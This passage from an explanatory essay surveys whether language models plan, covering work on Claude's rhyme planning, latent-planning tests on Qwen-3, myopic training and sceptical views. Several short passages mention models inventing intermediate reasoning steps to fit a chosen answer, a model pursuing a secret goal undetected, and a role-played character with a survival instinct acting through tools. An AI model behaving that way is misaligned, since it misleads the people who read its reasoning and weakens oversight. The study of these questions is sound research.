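| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Yes | The repair gains less than the thinking cost |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Yes | Rosie replaces it as planned, and the thinking gained nothing |
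| A spare tube, worse than the one Rosie brought | No | Rosie saves time and loses nothing |
| A slightly better spare, easy to compare | No | Rosie misses an improvement worth having |
| A slightly better spare, slow to compare | No | Rosie uses the worse tube but has time for more important work |

In the last row, Rosie passes over a better tube that it knows about, and Bratman and colleagues see no fault in that. An ideal robot would reconsider only when doing so was worth the effort. But it would need to know the result of its deliberation in advance, and then it could take the new option without deliberating.

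Designers have to settle for rules of thumb. If tubes are expensive, the robot Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one. If two replacement tubes are nearly identical, it should probably stick with the one it brought. A less cautious robot wastes less thought but misses more improvements, and a less bold one does the reverse. Bratman and colleagues present a design without experiments, so they don't measure how much an agent gains by committing to a plan.

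Philosophers disagree about how far such a rule should go. In a puzzle by Gregory Kavka, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill but won't kill you, and the money arrives in the morning, before you have to drink. By the afternoon you have no reason to go through with it. If you can foresee that, you may be unable to form the intention. Edward McClennen argued that a person should adopt a policy of sticking to such plans, because people with that policy get the money. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking is obviously a mistake. But he suggests that the answer may be different for a machine, because an engineer can build in whichever policy works best over the long run without having to convince the machine that each application makes sense.

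### What counts as evidence of commitment

On this view, an agent that replans from scratch at every step has no plan that lasts from one step to the next. It may still follow a steady route, because the same calculation on the same facts gives the same answer. A steady route is therefore poor evidence of commitment, as is a representation of the same future action at several successive steps.

A better test would compare two copies of an agent in the same situation, one that has already settled on a route and one that has just arrived. If the researcher then opens a slightly better route, both copies should take it if the agent replans from scratch. If the agent commits to its plans, the copy that had settled on a route might stay on it while the other takes the new one.

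Keeping to a route isn't enough to show that an agent has a settled intention either. The stored-value agent in the two-door room also kept to its old route for a while, but only because its values were out of date. A researcher would also have to check that an agent gives up its route when someone blocks it or when a much better one appears, and that the earlier choice affects which other options the agent considers along the way.

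On the search view, planning instead means evaluating alternatives, which MuZero does at every move without any commitment. Conversely, a person might book a flight without comparing it with others and then arrange a weekend around it. A language model that settles on a rhyme and then writes the line to reach it could be doing the same, if it never compared rhymes.

Recent tests of language-model agents show how easily one could mistake a failure to notice problems for commitment to a plan. These agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly and let it act through software tools. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, and checked every step against a hidden formal model of the task. The agents recognised that a task was impossible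 in fewer than 10 percent of the episodes where it was. One of the four language models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model from early 2025, so the figure may be too low for current models.

Researchers in the belief-desire-intention tradition expect an agent to drop an intention once it believes it can't succeed. An agent that keeps working on an impossible task looks very committed, but it may never have concluded that the task is impossible. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that their agents changed the state of the task far more often than they inspected it, and that most failed episodes ended when an agent tried an action that the current state didn't allow.

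## The view that a language model plans when a future word shapes the words before it

Some researchers hold that a language model plans when its network represents a word before the model writes it, and this representation affects both the word itself and the words leading up to it. A poet who needs a rhyme for "grab it" does something similar by thinking of "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. The poet could instead begin the line without a rhyme in mind and hope that a suitable word turns up at the end.

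*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) treats these effects as two parts of one mechanism. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of a later word, and this representation causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation changes the words in between so that they lead up to the later one. "Backward" refers only to the order of the words, since information still travels forward from the early representation to the words in between.

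### A line that ends in "rabbit"

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. They asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most probable token at each step, the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

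The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that fits both the rhyme and the words before it.

To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers trained a transcoder on Claude. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input to one part of a network and predicts that part's output, using features that are mostly inactive on any given text. This one had 30 million features. The researchers then graphed the features that contributed to "rabbit" and how those features affected one another. The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of Claude, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. They tested it by changing the features in Claude.

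According to the graph, much of the computation happened at the line break, before the second line began. The end of "grab it" activated features for its sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the second line, these word features increased the probability of "rabbit". They seem to be the ordinary features that respond when the model reads those words, not ones specific to planning.

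In one set of tests in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the researchers kept the words "His hunger was like a starving" and changed features only at the line break. The table gives the most probable endings, taken from the paper's figures.

| Change at the line break | Most probable endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6% |
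| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress the rhyming sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Replace the rhyming sound with "ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% |

The "green" feature came from another poem. Injecting it at the line break made "green" more probable, but injecting it at any other token the researchers tried had no effect.

These results support forward planning, but they don't show that the planned word affects the words before it, because the researchers had fixed those words. So they also traced how the model chose "like". The "rabbit" features at the line break activated features for comparisons, which usually respond just before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers kept only "His hunger was" from the line and suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", a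 change that began several words before the rhyme.

In another test, the model wrote the whole second line itself. With "rabbit" and "habit" suppressed and "green" injected, 73 percent of the lines ended in "green", such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". When the line was already written up to "starving", the three endings with "green" in the table had a combined probability of 41 percent, even though the researchers injected the "green" feature three times as strongly. The model seems to reach "green" more easily when it can write the words that lead up to it, as one would expect if it plans backward.

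The unmodified model was less likely to produce "rabbit" than the famous line suggests. When the researchers drew 500 samples of the second line instead of taking the most probable token each time, 34 percent ended in "habit", 34 percent in "it" and 22 percent in "rabbit". Suppressing "rabbit" reduced its share to 2 percent and raised that of "it" to 44 percent, but "habit" fell to 26 percent instead of rising. The features influence the ending but do not fully determine it.

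### How far the couplet result reaches

Lindsey and colleagues also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. In most cases the injected word didn't rhyme with the first line, so the injection could override the rhyme scheme. The 70 percent figure measures how much control the features have when researchers force them on, not how often the model plans without intervention.

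"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports finding features for planned words in only about half of the poems examined. It suggests that the transcoder may have lacked features for some of the planned words, or that the model may not always plan.

The printed examples also vary in how well the new line prepares for its ending. After a first line about moonlight, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads naturally to the last word. After a line about a bot named Claude, it produced "who tried to be helpful and green", where almost any adjective would have fit. One example for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as well as the word. Maar and colleagues count backward planning as successful only if the words in between make the later word more likely. For that part of their case, Lindsey and colleagues present sample lines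 and the frequencies of final words, but they do not measure how well each line prepares for its ending.

They report that their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases existence proofs drawn from a biased sample. Maar and colleagues add that outsiders cannot reproduce the result because the model is closed. Attempts with open models have given mixed results. Maar and colleagues report both kinds of planning in couplets, while Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found little backward planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where an intervention can change it.

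One example is still enough to refute the claim that a model trained on next-token prediction can only improvise, and the poem is not the only one. In another of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies, the model already represented its final answer while writing out its reasoning. It worked backward from that answer to invent an intermediate result that would lead to it. A reader would have taken the intermediate result for a step towards the answer.

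### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen turned the couplet result into a general test. Suppose a model has received n tokens. It engages in latent planning if it has a representation of a word or concept t that meets two conditions:

1. The representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
2. The representation causes the model to output a context that licenses t.

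The first condition excludes the word that the model is about to write, because the next token is at position n + 1. A context licenses a word if it makes the word fit. For example, "an" licenses "accountant" because "a accountant" is ungrammatical.

Their counterexample is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the word "Texas", a model may already represent Austin, and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. If so, the model meets the first condition. But the representation probably doesn't affect the word "is", so the model does nothing to prepare for "Austin". It would still write "is" if it had no idea which city was the capital, or if it wrongly expected Houston.

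The second condition therefore requires that a different later word would have led to different earlier words. If the model were about to write "biologist" instead of "accountant", it would have to write "a" instead of "an" first.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, an earlier version of the paper, calls this definition stringent. (A forward pass is a single run of the network, which produces one token.) It is stricter than the standard in earlier work, which counted a model as planning whenever a probe could read a future word from its activations. But it requires much less than the search view, since one word and one adjustment to its context can satisfy it.

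### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen applied the test to Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They mainly used five models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights (0.6B to 14B). In each of three tasks, the model had to choose a function word that agrees with a content word it hadn't written yet.

| Choice | Example | Correct next word | Later word | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
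| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

In the first task, 353 of the examples require "a" and 105 require "an". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77 percent of the time without planning. The researchers therefore report recall for each word separately, meaning the share of examples requiring that word in which the model chose it.

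All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a". The two smallest models chose "a" every time. The 4B and 8B models chose "an" more often, but only the 14B model had a recall above 0.8 for it. The model size needed to do well depends on the task. The 8B model chose perfectly between "is" and "are". No model's recall of the Spanish "la" exceeded 0.6, perhaps because Qwen-3 is weaker in languages other than English and Chinese.

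The small models failed the second task even though they could do the arithmetic. Every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the correct verb, and the smaller models still did so after the wrong verb, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog". The larger models did much worse after the wrong verb. Given an incorrect "is", they tended to write "1" even if more animals were left, so the phrase was grammatical but the count was wrong.

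This last result shows why correct grammar is weak evidence of planning. A model can write "a" without any plan and then choose a later word that fits it, such as "bookkeeper". A reader couldn't tell from the sentence whether the model had planned "bookkeeper" from the start. To find out which word determined the other, Hanna and Ameisen had to intervene before the model wrote either.

The researchers used transcoders to find features that were active at the last word of the input and represented a later word. In the accountant example, an "accountant" feature activated features that raised the probability of "an". The researchers then set the planning features to zero where the model had chosen correctly, and multiplied them by five where it had chosen wrongly.

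Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely, and amplifying them made it much more likely, but both effects appeared almost only when the correct article was "an". This makes sense if the model writes "a", the more common article, by default and needs information about the coming noun only to write "an". As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen active features. Zeroing these occasionally did some harm, but amplifying them never helped.

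Amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models. They had far fewer active planning features when they failed on "an" than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but not to activate it reliably. The two smallest models seldom had any active planning features.

### Could the model have stored the whole phrase?

A sceptic can explain the results of these interventions without planning. Perhaps the "accountant" feature directly makes "an" more likely, as a side effect of how the network represents words that begin with a vowel. Another part of the network would recognise that an article is due and raise the probability of both "a" and "an", and the "accountant" feature would then make "an" the likelier of the two. The network would need no separate step to work out which article the noun takes.

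Hanna and Ameisen tested this by amplifying and zeroing the planning features again while holding all the model's other features fixed, so that the planning features could act on the output directly but not through the features that promote "an". Zeroing them now did less harm, and amplifying them lowered the probability of the correct article as often as it raised it. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through other features. They also activated the planning features while the models were continuing children's stories. The models often wrote the planned word, but seldom with "a" or "an" before it. If the feature for a noun directly promoted its article, the article should have appeared more often.

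An objection that is harder to answer is that the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. The two words often appear together in English, so a network could store them as a unit. It would then begin the phrase with "an" for the same reason that it begins "accountant" with "acc", and producing the first syllable of a word is not usually considered preparation for the second.

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the same mechanism appears when a model writes "there is 1 dog left". A network is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a unit, yet features for the number 1 activate features that promote "is". When they amplified the number features in models that had failed, "is" became more likely.

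The reply weakens the objection, but its evidence is narrow. The interventions on this task affected only the examples that required "is", and in all of those the answer is 1. A sceptic could say that the network has stored the short, common sequence "is 1". Cases in which the two words are further apart or appear together less often would help to test this.

Two smaller experiments partly address this. Chinese requires a measure word between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread", and the correct one depends on the noun. Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that call for different measure words, then suppressed the features for one sentence's noun and activated those for another's. In the most successful model, the measure word changed to match the new noun in 52.2 percent of cases. Success rates were around half as high when the researchers blocked indirect effects. Chinese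 measure words often stand next to their nouns, so the result only partly answers the phrase objection. Maar and colleagues found signs in a 27B model that an answer several tokens away can affect whether a verb is singular or plural. The phrase explanation fits that result less well, but they describe the experiment as small.

### Are small models planning too?

Maar and colleagues also ran a larger experiment on the choice between "a" and "an", and its results conflict with the idea that planning begins at around 14 billion weights. They tested 23 open models from four families, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. The models answered questions whose answers came from 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", in which one noun takes "an" and the other "a".

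For each pair, the researchers averaged a model's activations at the end of the questions about one noun and subtracted the average for the other. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added the result to the activations at the end of a new question. When the question was about an eye and the added vector favoured "heart", the model answered "heart" more often. It also wrote "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun. The articles shifted this way in all 23 models.

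The two studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Hanna and Ameisen's threshold is the size at which a model reliably chooses "an" without intervention. Maar and colleagues measured whether an intervention could shift the article in the right direction, which requires only that a connection exists between the future word and the article. Hanna and Ameisen also found such a connection below their threshold, in the 4B and 8B models.

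The results for the smallest models are harder to reconcile. Hanna and Ameisen found almost no planning features in models below 2B, whereas Maar and colleagues could change the article by steering even a 1B model. The transcoders may have missed something in the small models. Steering can also make a model do what it wouldn't do by itself, so the small models may have a connection that they rarely use. The tasks also differed, as one was answering a question and the other was completing a description. In addition, Maar and colleagues chose the layer and position where steering worked best for each pair of nouns.

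Hanna and Ameisen doubt that planning appears at a single point. They think models learn it piece by piece, starting with cases that are common in the training text and add a lot to the training loss when the model gets them wrong. Even their 14B model had different mechanisms for different tasks.

They also looked for backward planning in ordinary prose, where preparing for a later word takes more than choosing one function word. They activated features for particular words while the models continued children's stories, then checked whether the new text contained the word, led up to it and made sense. Activating "night" sometimes produced "in the night", and activating "dream" produced "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, at most 10 percent of the continuations passed all three checks. The 14B model is small and Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, so none of these results shows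 the limit of what current models can do.

### What this view does not require

Hanna and Ameisen begin from an everyday idea of planning, in which someone works out which actions will achieve a goal and in what order, but their two conditions are weaker. A model can meet both with "accountant" as its only candidate, without predicting how the sentence would turn out with another word or comparing the two versions. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both active in Claude, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that the model considers alternatives, but the definition would still apply if only "rabbit" had been active. Unlike Bratman's account, the definition also doesn't require the model to keep its chosen word when a better one becomes available.

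A system can plan on one view without planning on the other, so this view is not just a weaker version of the search view. In MuZero's search, later moves in the tree help determine the present one, which resembles backward planning. But the first condition requires the representation of a future output to cause that output. MuZero searches again before each move, so its representation of a move ten steps ahead doesn't cause it to play that move when the time comes. This is not a fault in Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since they wrote them for language models.

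The definition also doesn't require a goal beyond the text. The model plans a word or concept that it will write, and it can prepare for "rabbit" without trying to bring about anything in the world. Hanna and Ameisen study latent planning partly because a model that could plan without writing its plan down might pursue a secret goal undetected. They suggest that researchers looking for such a goal may have to trace the causes of a larger action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, because the goal may not be evident from any single word in the output.

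## The view that models trained to predict text anticipate but do not plan

Sceptics about planning in language models think that a network trained on next-token prediction resembles someone listening to a poem, who may guess a rhyme before it comes. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a listener might expect "rabbit", and would then be less surprised by "like a starving". The listener uses information about a later word to predict earlier ones, without having planned the line as the poet did.

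Some who hold this view doubt that models do much computation to prepare for later words. Others argue that a network with a fixed amount of computation per word can't reason its way to a plan, or that any plan in the text belongs to the writer the model imitates.

### Breadcrumbs and pre-caching

A network may hold information about later words only because the same information helps it predict the next one. Suppose a story has just mentioned Paris. A model that represents "France" can better predict the next word, and the same representation will help again when a character buys a baguette twenty words later.

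In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "breadcrumbs" for features that help most with the present prediction and also help most with later ones. The network does no extra work for the later predictions. The alternative is pre-caching, in which the network computes something irrelevant to the present prediction because it may be useful for a later one.

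Next-token prediction can reward pre-caching because an error in a later prediction also adjusts the earlier computation behind it. Let gᵢⱼ be the change to the computation at position i that would lower the loss at position j. Training adjusts the weights by the sum of

gᵢᵢ + gᵢ,ᵢ₊₁ + gᵢ,ᵢ₊₂ + …

over all positions i. The first term improves the prediction that the network makes at position i itself. The other terms push the network to do things at position i that help with later predictions, and only these terms can reward pre-caching.

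Wu and colleagues tested how much those terms matter by deleting them. In their "myopic" training, the network still uses its earlier activations, but an error at a later position no longer adjusts the computation that produced them. A myopic network can therefore follow breadcrumbs, but its training does not reward pre-caching. The myopia gap is the difference in loss between myopic and ordinary networks.

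They first built a task that is very hard without pre-caching. At each step, a small two-layer transformer receives a random number x and the result of a biased coin toss. On tails, it has to return x. On heads, it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. Computing ten sines at once is too much for one layer, so the network does best if it computes the sine of each number as it arrives and adds the sines up later, even though the sine of a number never helps with the answer at its own position.

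The ordinary network learned to compute the sines in advance even when heads came up only 1 percent of the time, so that about nine in ten were never needed. A probe could read sin(10x) for the current number after the first layer, and for the previous ten numbers after the second. The ordinary network's error, scaled for how often heads came up, was at most 0.10, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic network. A network that always answered zero would have scored 1.26.

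Transformers can evidently pre-cache when a task requires it, but predicting ordinary text may not. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on 64-token passages. The table gives the average loss per token.

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of reading the earlier text. In a further test, the researchers trained a network that used the ordinary model's activations for earlier positions and only had to predict the next token. Its loss was just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy on the next token to improve later predictions.

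The gap grew with size in Pythia, a family of open models, across versions with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models prepare for the future in a way small ones do not. However, the models had already been through ordinary training before the researchers retrained them myopically, and the passages were again only 64 tokens long. The experiment can't show how much a current model would lose from myopic training.

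The task matters at least as much as the model's size. Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic networks with GPT-2's architecture to multiply. The ordinary network correctly multiplied a four-digit number by an eight-digit number 99 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the myopic network. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary network, probably because it used those positions for intermediate calculations. The same padding cut the myopic network's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers from 39 to 5 percent.

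### What later work has added

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple grammar didn't require pre-caching. Pre-caching seemed to matter for broader properties of a story, such as how far into the story a passage came.

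Rofin and colleagues also identified a way besides pre-caching that a network can acquire features that don't help predict the next token. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute a feature because it is useful at one position, it will tend to compute it at others too. They call this circuit sharing. So a feature that doesn't help predict the next token isn't proof that training produced it to help predict later ones.

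Rofin and colleagues' evidence from a larger model favours the sceptic. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they deleted features one at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the total effect on later tokens. They took a feature that mostly affected later tokens to be a sign of pre-caching. Separately, they trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places further on from the model's activations. If the model's information about later tokens came from pre-caching, the map should have relied mainly on features that mostly affect those tokens, but it relied on them less than on the others. They conclude that models can look ahead because predictions at different positions need similar features, not because the models plan implicitly.

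*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also suggests that models usually anticipate little. It reports that while a model writes out its reasoning, its activations generally contain less information about a token the further ahead that token is, measured up to eight tokens ahead. There are exceptions in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

These findings are good evidence about ordinary text on average, but they could easily miss a plan that appears only at particular points in a text. A linear map that has to work on every kind of document gains little from a "rabbit" feature that is active at the end of a few lines of verse. Lindsey and colleagues found that feature because they looked where a poet would need a plan.

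The distinction also does not match the dispute about planning, because whether a feature is a breadcrumb depends on why training produced it, while Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning concern what the feature does. Their feature for the upcoming word "accountant" could be a breadcrumb and still meet both conditions. The next token in their example is "an", and the feature helps predict it, so training could produce the feature without any signal from later positions.

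Conversely, a network can pre-cache without planning. In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the network has to identify the token that most often followed the letter A, which it does by recording at each position whether the preceding token was an A. Myopic networks couldn't learn the task, so the record is a clear case of pre-caching, but it describes only the preceding token. The sceptic is right that we can't infer a plan just because a network holds useful information about later text, though showing that the information is a breadcrumb doesn't rule out a plan either.

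### Can a system with a fixed budget plan?

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, raises a more sweeping objection with Valmeekam and colleagues in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They argue that a system which takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is asking a language model to answer yes or no to whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms. In first-order logic, a procedure can always confirm a theorem that does follow, but it may run forever on one that doesn't. The model would answer as quickly as it answers anything else, so it can't be searching for a proof until it finds one.

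Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, says that language models perform "universal approximate retrieval" instead of planning. They rebuild a likely answer word by word from patterns in their training text, rather than retrieving a stored answer exactly, as a database does, so the answer can be new, but it can also be wrong.

His group tested this with Blocks World, a standard puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. They replaced the names of the actions and conditions with misleading ones, so that the model had to "attack" or "feast" where it would normally pick up or unstack a block. The rules stayed the same, so conventional planning programs, which use only the rules, were unaffected. Without a worked example in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of 600 problems with the ordinary names and none with the misleading ones. GPT-4 solved 210 with the ordinary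 names and 1 with the misleading ones.

These results are strong evidence that the models of that time relied on familiar wording, but they don't show exactly why the models failed. Kambhampati himself divides planning into knowing what the actions do and assembling them into a sequence that works. A model that can't keep track of what "feast" does may fail at the first part before it reaches the second.

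The argument from constant time is meant to apply to any such model, however good its scores. The computation per token is not quite constant, because attending to a longer text takes more arithmetic, but the number of layers is fixed, and so is the number of successive steps the network can perform before it has to produce a token. This limits the size of the problems it can solve in a single pass. For example, if each fork in a maze doubles the number of routes, a network with enough computation to compare 1,000 routes could compare every route through a maze with nine forks, which has 512, but not through one with ten, which has 1,024.

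This network can still count as planning in the smaller maze even though it would fail in the larger one. The fixed number of simulations AlphaZero used in training was far too small to solve chess, but the program still chose its moves by predicting and evaluating their consequences.

Kambhampati and colleagues could reply that by "principled reasoning" they mean a procedure that guarantees a correct answer. They recommend using a language model to propose plans and a separate program to check them, because the checker can guarantee correctness. By that definition, their conclusion about language models is right. But AlphaZero can't guarantee a correct answer either, and neither can people. The argument shows that a network can't solve problems of every size in a single pass, but it doesn't establish whether the network plans when it solves the problems it can handle.

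A model can also get around the limit by writing intermediate steps, because each step gives it another pass through its layers, with the earlier steps available to read. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues answered that asking for intermediate steps changes the original prompt. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) accepts that such steps improve performance and credits models that produce them with recent advances in planning. It now objects mainly to reading the steps as a record of reasoning. Developers often reward a model only for a correct final answer, which does not ensure that the steps before it are valid.

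One example Kambhampati and colleagues give is the "aha" that DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote in the middle of a solution. When a person says "aha", something has usually just changed in their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the model has no such internal state, because the next pass through the network differs from the last only by one extra word of input. The network's activations do depend only on its weights and the text so far, but they can still partly determine what the model writes. In the couplet experiment, Lindsey and colleagues changed only activations at the line break, without changing the text, and the model wrote a different ending.

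The evidence on written reasoning steps is mixed. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 percent of the steps had little causal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. This is a good reason to distrust any particular step, but many other steps may have mattered. *LexiCon* (2025), a test of planning under extra constraints, found that GPT-5, o3 and three other reasoning models got sharply worse as the number of constraints rose. Both a system that retrieves familiar plans and one that searches with a limited budget would get worse in this way.

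### Whose plan is it?

A sceptic could accept that a model represents "rabbit" early and that this representation shapes the line, but still argue that the model may only have inferred what a poet would be planning. The listener in the opening example also represents "rabbit" early, without planning the line.

The pseudonymous writer janus (2022) developed this idea in the essay *Simulators*, which compares a model trained on next-token prediction to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. Physics can give rise to a person who plans a holiday without planning anything itself. In the same way, a model can write the speech of a patient schemer and then that of an impulsive child without having the goals of either.

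Knowing what an author believes and wants helps to predict what they will write. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes how a model could infer these beliefs and wants from the text so far and use them to continue as that author would. On this account, the network does contain something like a plan, but it is the model's estimate of the author's plan.

Unlike a planner, a model that only anticipates does not commit to one word. Suppose a text describes someone who handles financial records, and the model estimates a 70 percent chance that the author has "accountant" in mind and a 30 percent chance of "bookkeeper". It should give "an" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3. If "a" is sampled, the model revises its estimate and will probably go on to write "bookkeeper". An author who had settled on "accountant" would have written "an" every time. The model behaves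 like a population of authors, 70 percent of whom had chosen "accountant" and 30 percent "bookkeeper".

*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives a similar example from the game of twenty questions. A person who plays honestly thinks of an object and answers questions about it. A chatbot may answer just as sensibly without having chosen an object. If the user gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The couplet model behaved somewhat similarly, ending its lines in different words from one sample to the next.

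This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a plan is a settled intention in Bratman's sense. It is less of a problem for Hanna and Ameisen's definition, which requires only that a representation of the later word cause that word and prepare the text for it. The estimate that the author means "accountant" can meet both conditions.

The comparison with a listener also fails when the model is writing, because a listener's guess has no effect on the poem. Suppose the poet stops after the first line, and the listener has to continue by saying whatever word seems most likely to come next. The listener's expectation of "rabbit" now helps to produce a line that ends in "rabbit". During training, a language model is like the listener who only guesses, because teacher forcing fixes the text whatever the model predicts. When someone uses the model to write, it may do the same computation, but its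 predictions become the text and so control what comes next.

Attributing the plan to a character the model is playing does not help much. The imitated poet has no mind apart from the network's activations, so if something in the computation prepares for the rhyme, it is in the network. Shanahan and colleagues favour describing models in terms of role play, but they warn that this description should not reassure us. A system that merely plays a character with an instinct for survival might do as much harm as a person under serious threat if it can act through email or other tools.

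The idea of a simulator originally described models trained only to predict text. Developers now usually train models further with rewards, and the idea fits these models less well. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after training on human preferences. After this training, the models were worse at predicting ordinary documents, and their separate answers to the same prompt shared many phrases. The researchers suggest that the models use these phrases as a scaffold for long answers. A model that gets worse at predicting other people's text while developing its own patterns seems less like a listener who only anticipates what comes next. One could still say that the model has learned to play a single character very consistently, but then the character's plans are harder to distinguish from the model's.

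Whether a plan belongs to the model or to a character in the prompt matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere. A character's plan may vanish when the prompt changes, while a plan that comes from a goal training has built into the model may reappear with many different prompts. Researchers can investigate this by varying the prompt, but they won't learn from it whether the model planned any particular line.

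### Two robots walking north

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers an answer to sceptics of this kind in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argues that an observer can predict what a system will do by assuming that it is rational, working out what it should believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to do whatever best serves those wants. Most people who play against a chess computer do this. They expect it to save its queen, although they know nothing about its code. Dennett holds that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, the system really does have beliefs and goals, and there is no further fact about whether it only behaves as if it had them.

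He doesn't think this makes everything an agent. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes it is already there. That would correctly predict that it stays put, but we could have predicted the same thing without mentioning beliefs and wants.

We can test this view with two robots that each go one mile north every day. The first is trying to reach the North Pole, while the second just follows the rule "go one mile north". On clear ice, nobody could tell them apart. The rule predicts both robots perfectly, so the intentional stance doesn't improve our predictions, even for the robot that has a goal. We have to change the situation to see a difference.

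| Change | Robot trying to reach the pole | Robot following the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | Goes one mile north | Goes one mile north |
| A crevasse lies across the route | Goes around it, even if this means going south for a day | Stops at the edge or falls in |
| Someone gives it a faster motor | Can cover more than a mile a day | Still covers one mile a day |
| It arrives at the pole | Stops | Can't follow its rule, because every direction is south |

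An observer who assumed that the second robot wanted to reach the pole would be wrong in the second row. Dennett and the sceptic can therefore agree that the robots differ and on which experiments would show it. A record of where a system has gone isn't enough to show that it has a goal, because the observer also needs to know what it would do if its usual route were closed.

Suppose a third robot has an enormous table in which an engineer has stored the best move for every position and every obstacle on the ice. This robot goes around the crevasse and stops at the pole, so we can predict it from the intentional stance as well as we can predict the first. On the search view, though, it isn't planning, because it looks up each move without predicting where the move will lead. Dennett's test can show that a system's behaviour is organised around a goal, but not how the system produces that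 behaviour. The example is unrealistic for the whole Arctic, because no real table could cover enough situations, but perhaps not for a small puzzle.

The couplet experiment is somewhat like the crevasse example. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" early in the line, the model took another route to a rhyme and wrote "a powerful habit". An observer would expect this from a model that was trying to rhyme, but not from one following a fixed rule for the next few words. The model's flexibility was limited, though, and it found no likely ending when the researchers suppressed both rhyming words and fixed the rest of the line.

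Dennett's intentional stance can also help determine whose plan it is. Suppose a model trained only on records of chess games is continuing a game by a weak player. An observer who treats the model as trying to win will expect the best move it can find, while one who treats the weak player as trying to win with limited skill will expect a blunder. If the model blunders here but plays well when continuing a grandmaster's game, the second observer predicts it better, and on Dennett's view the goal of winning belongs to the players it imitates.

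## Does information about the future inside a network show that it has a plan?

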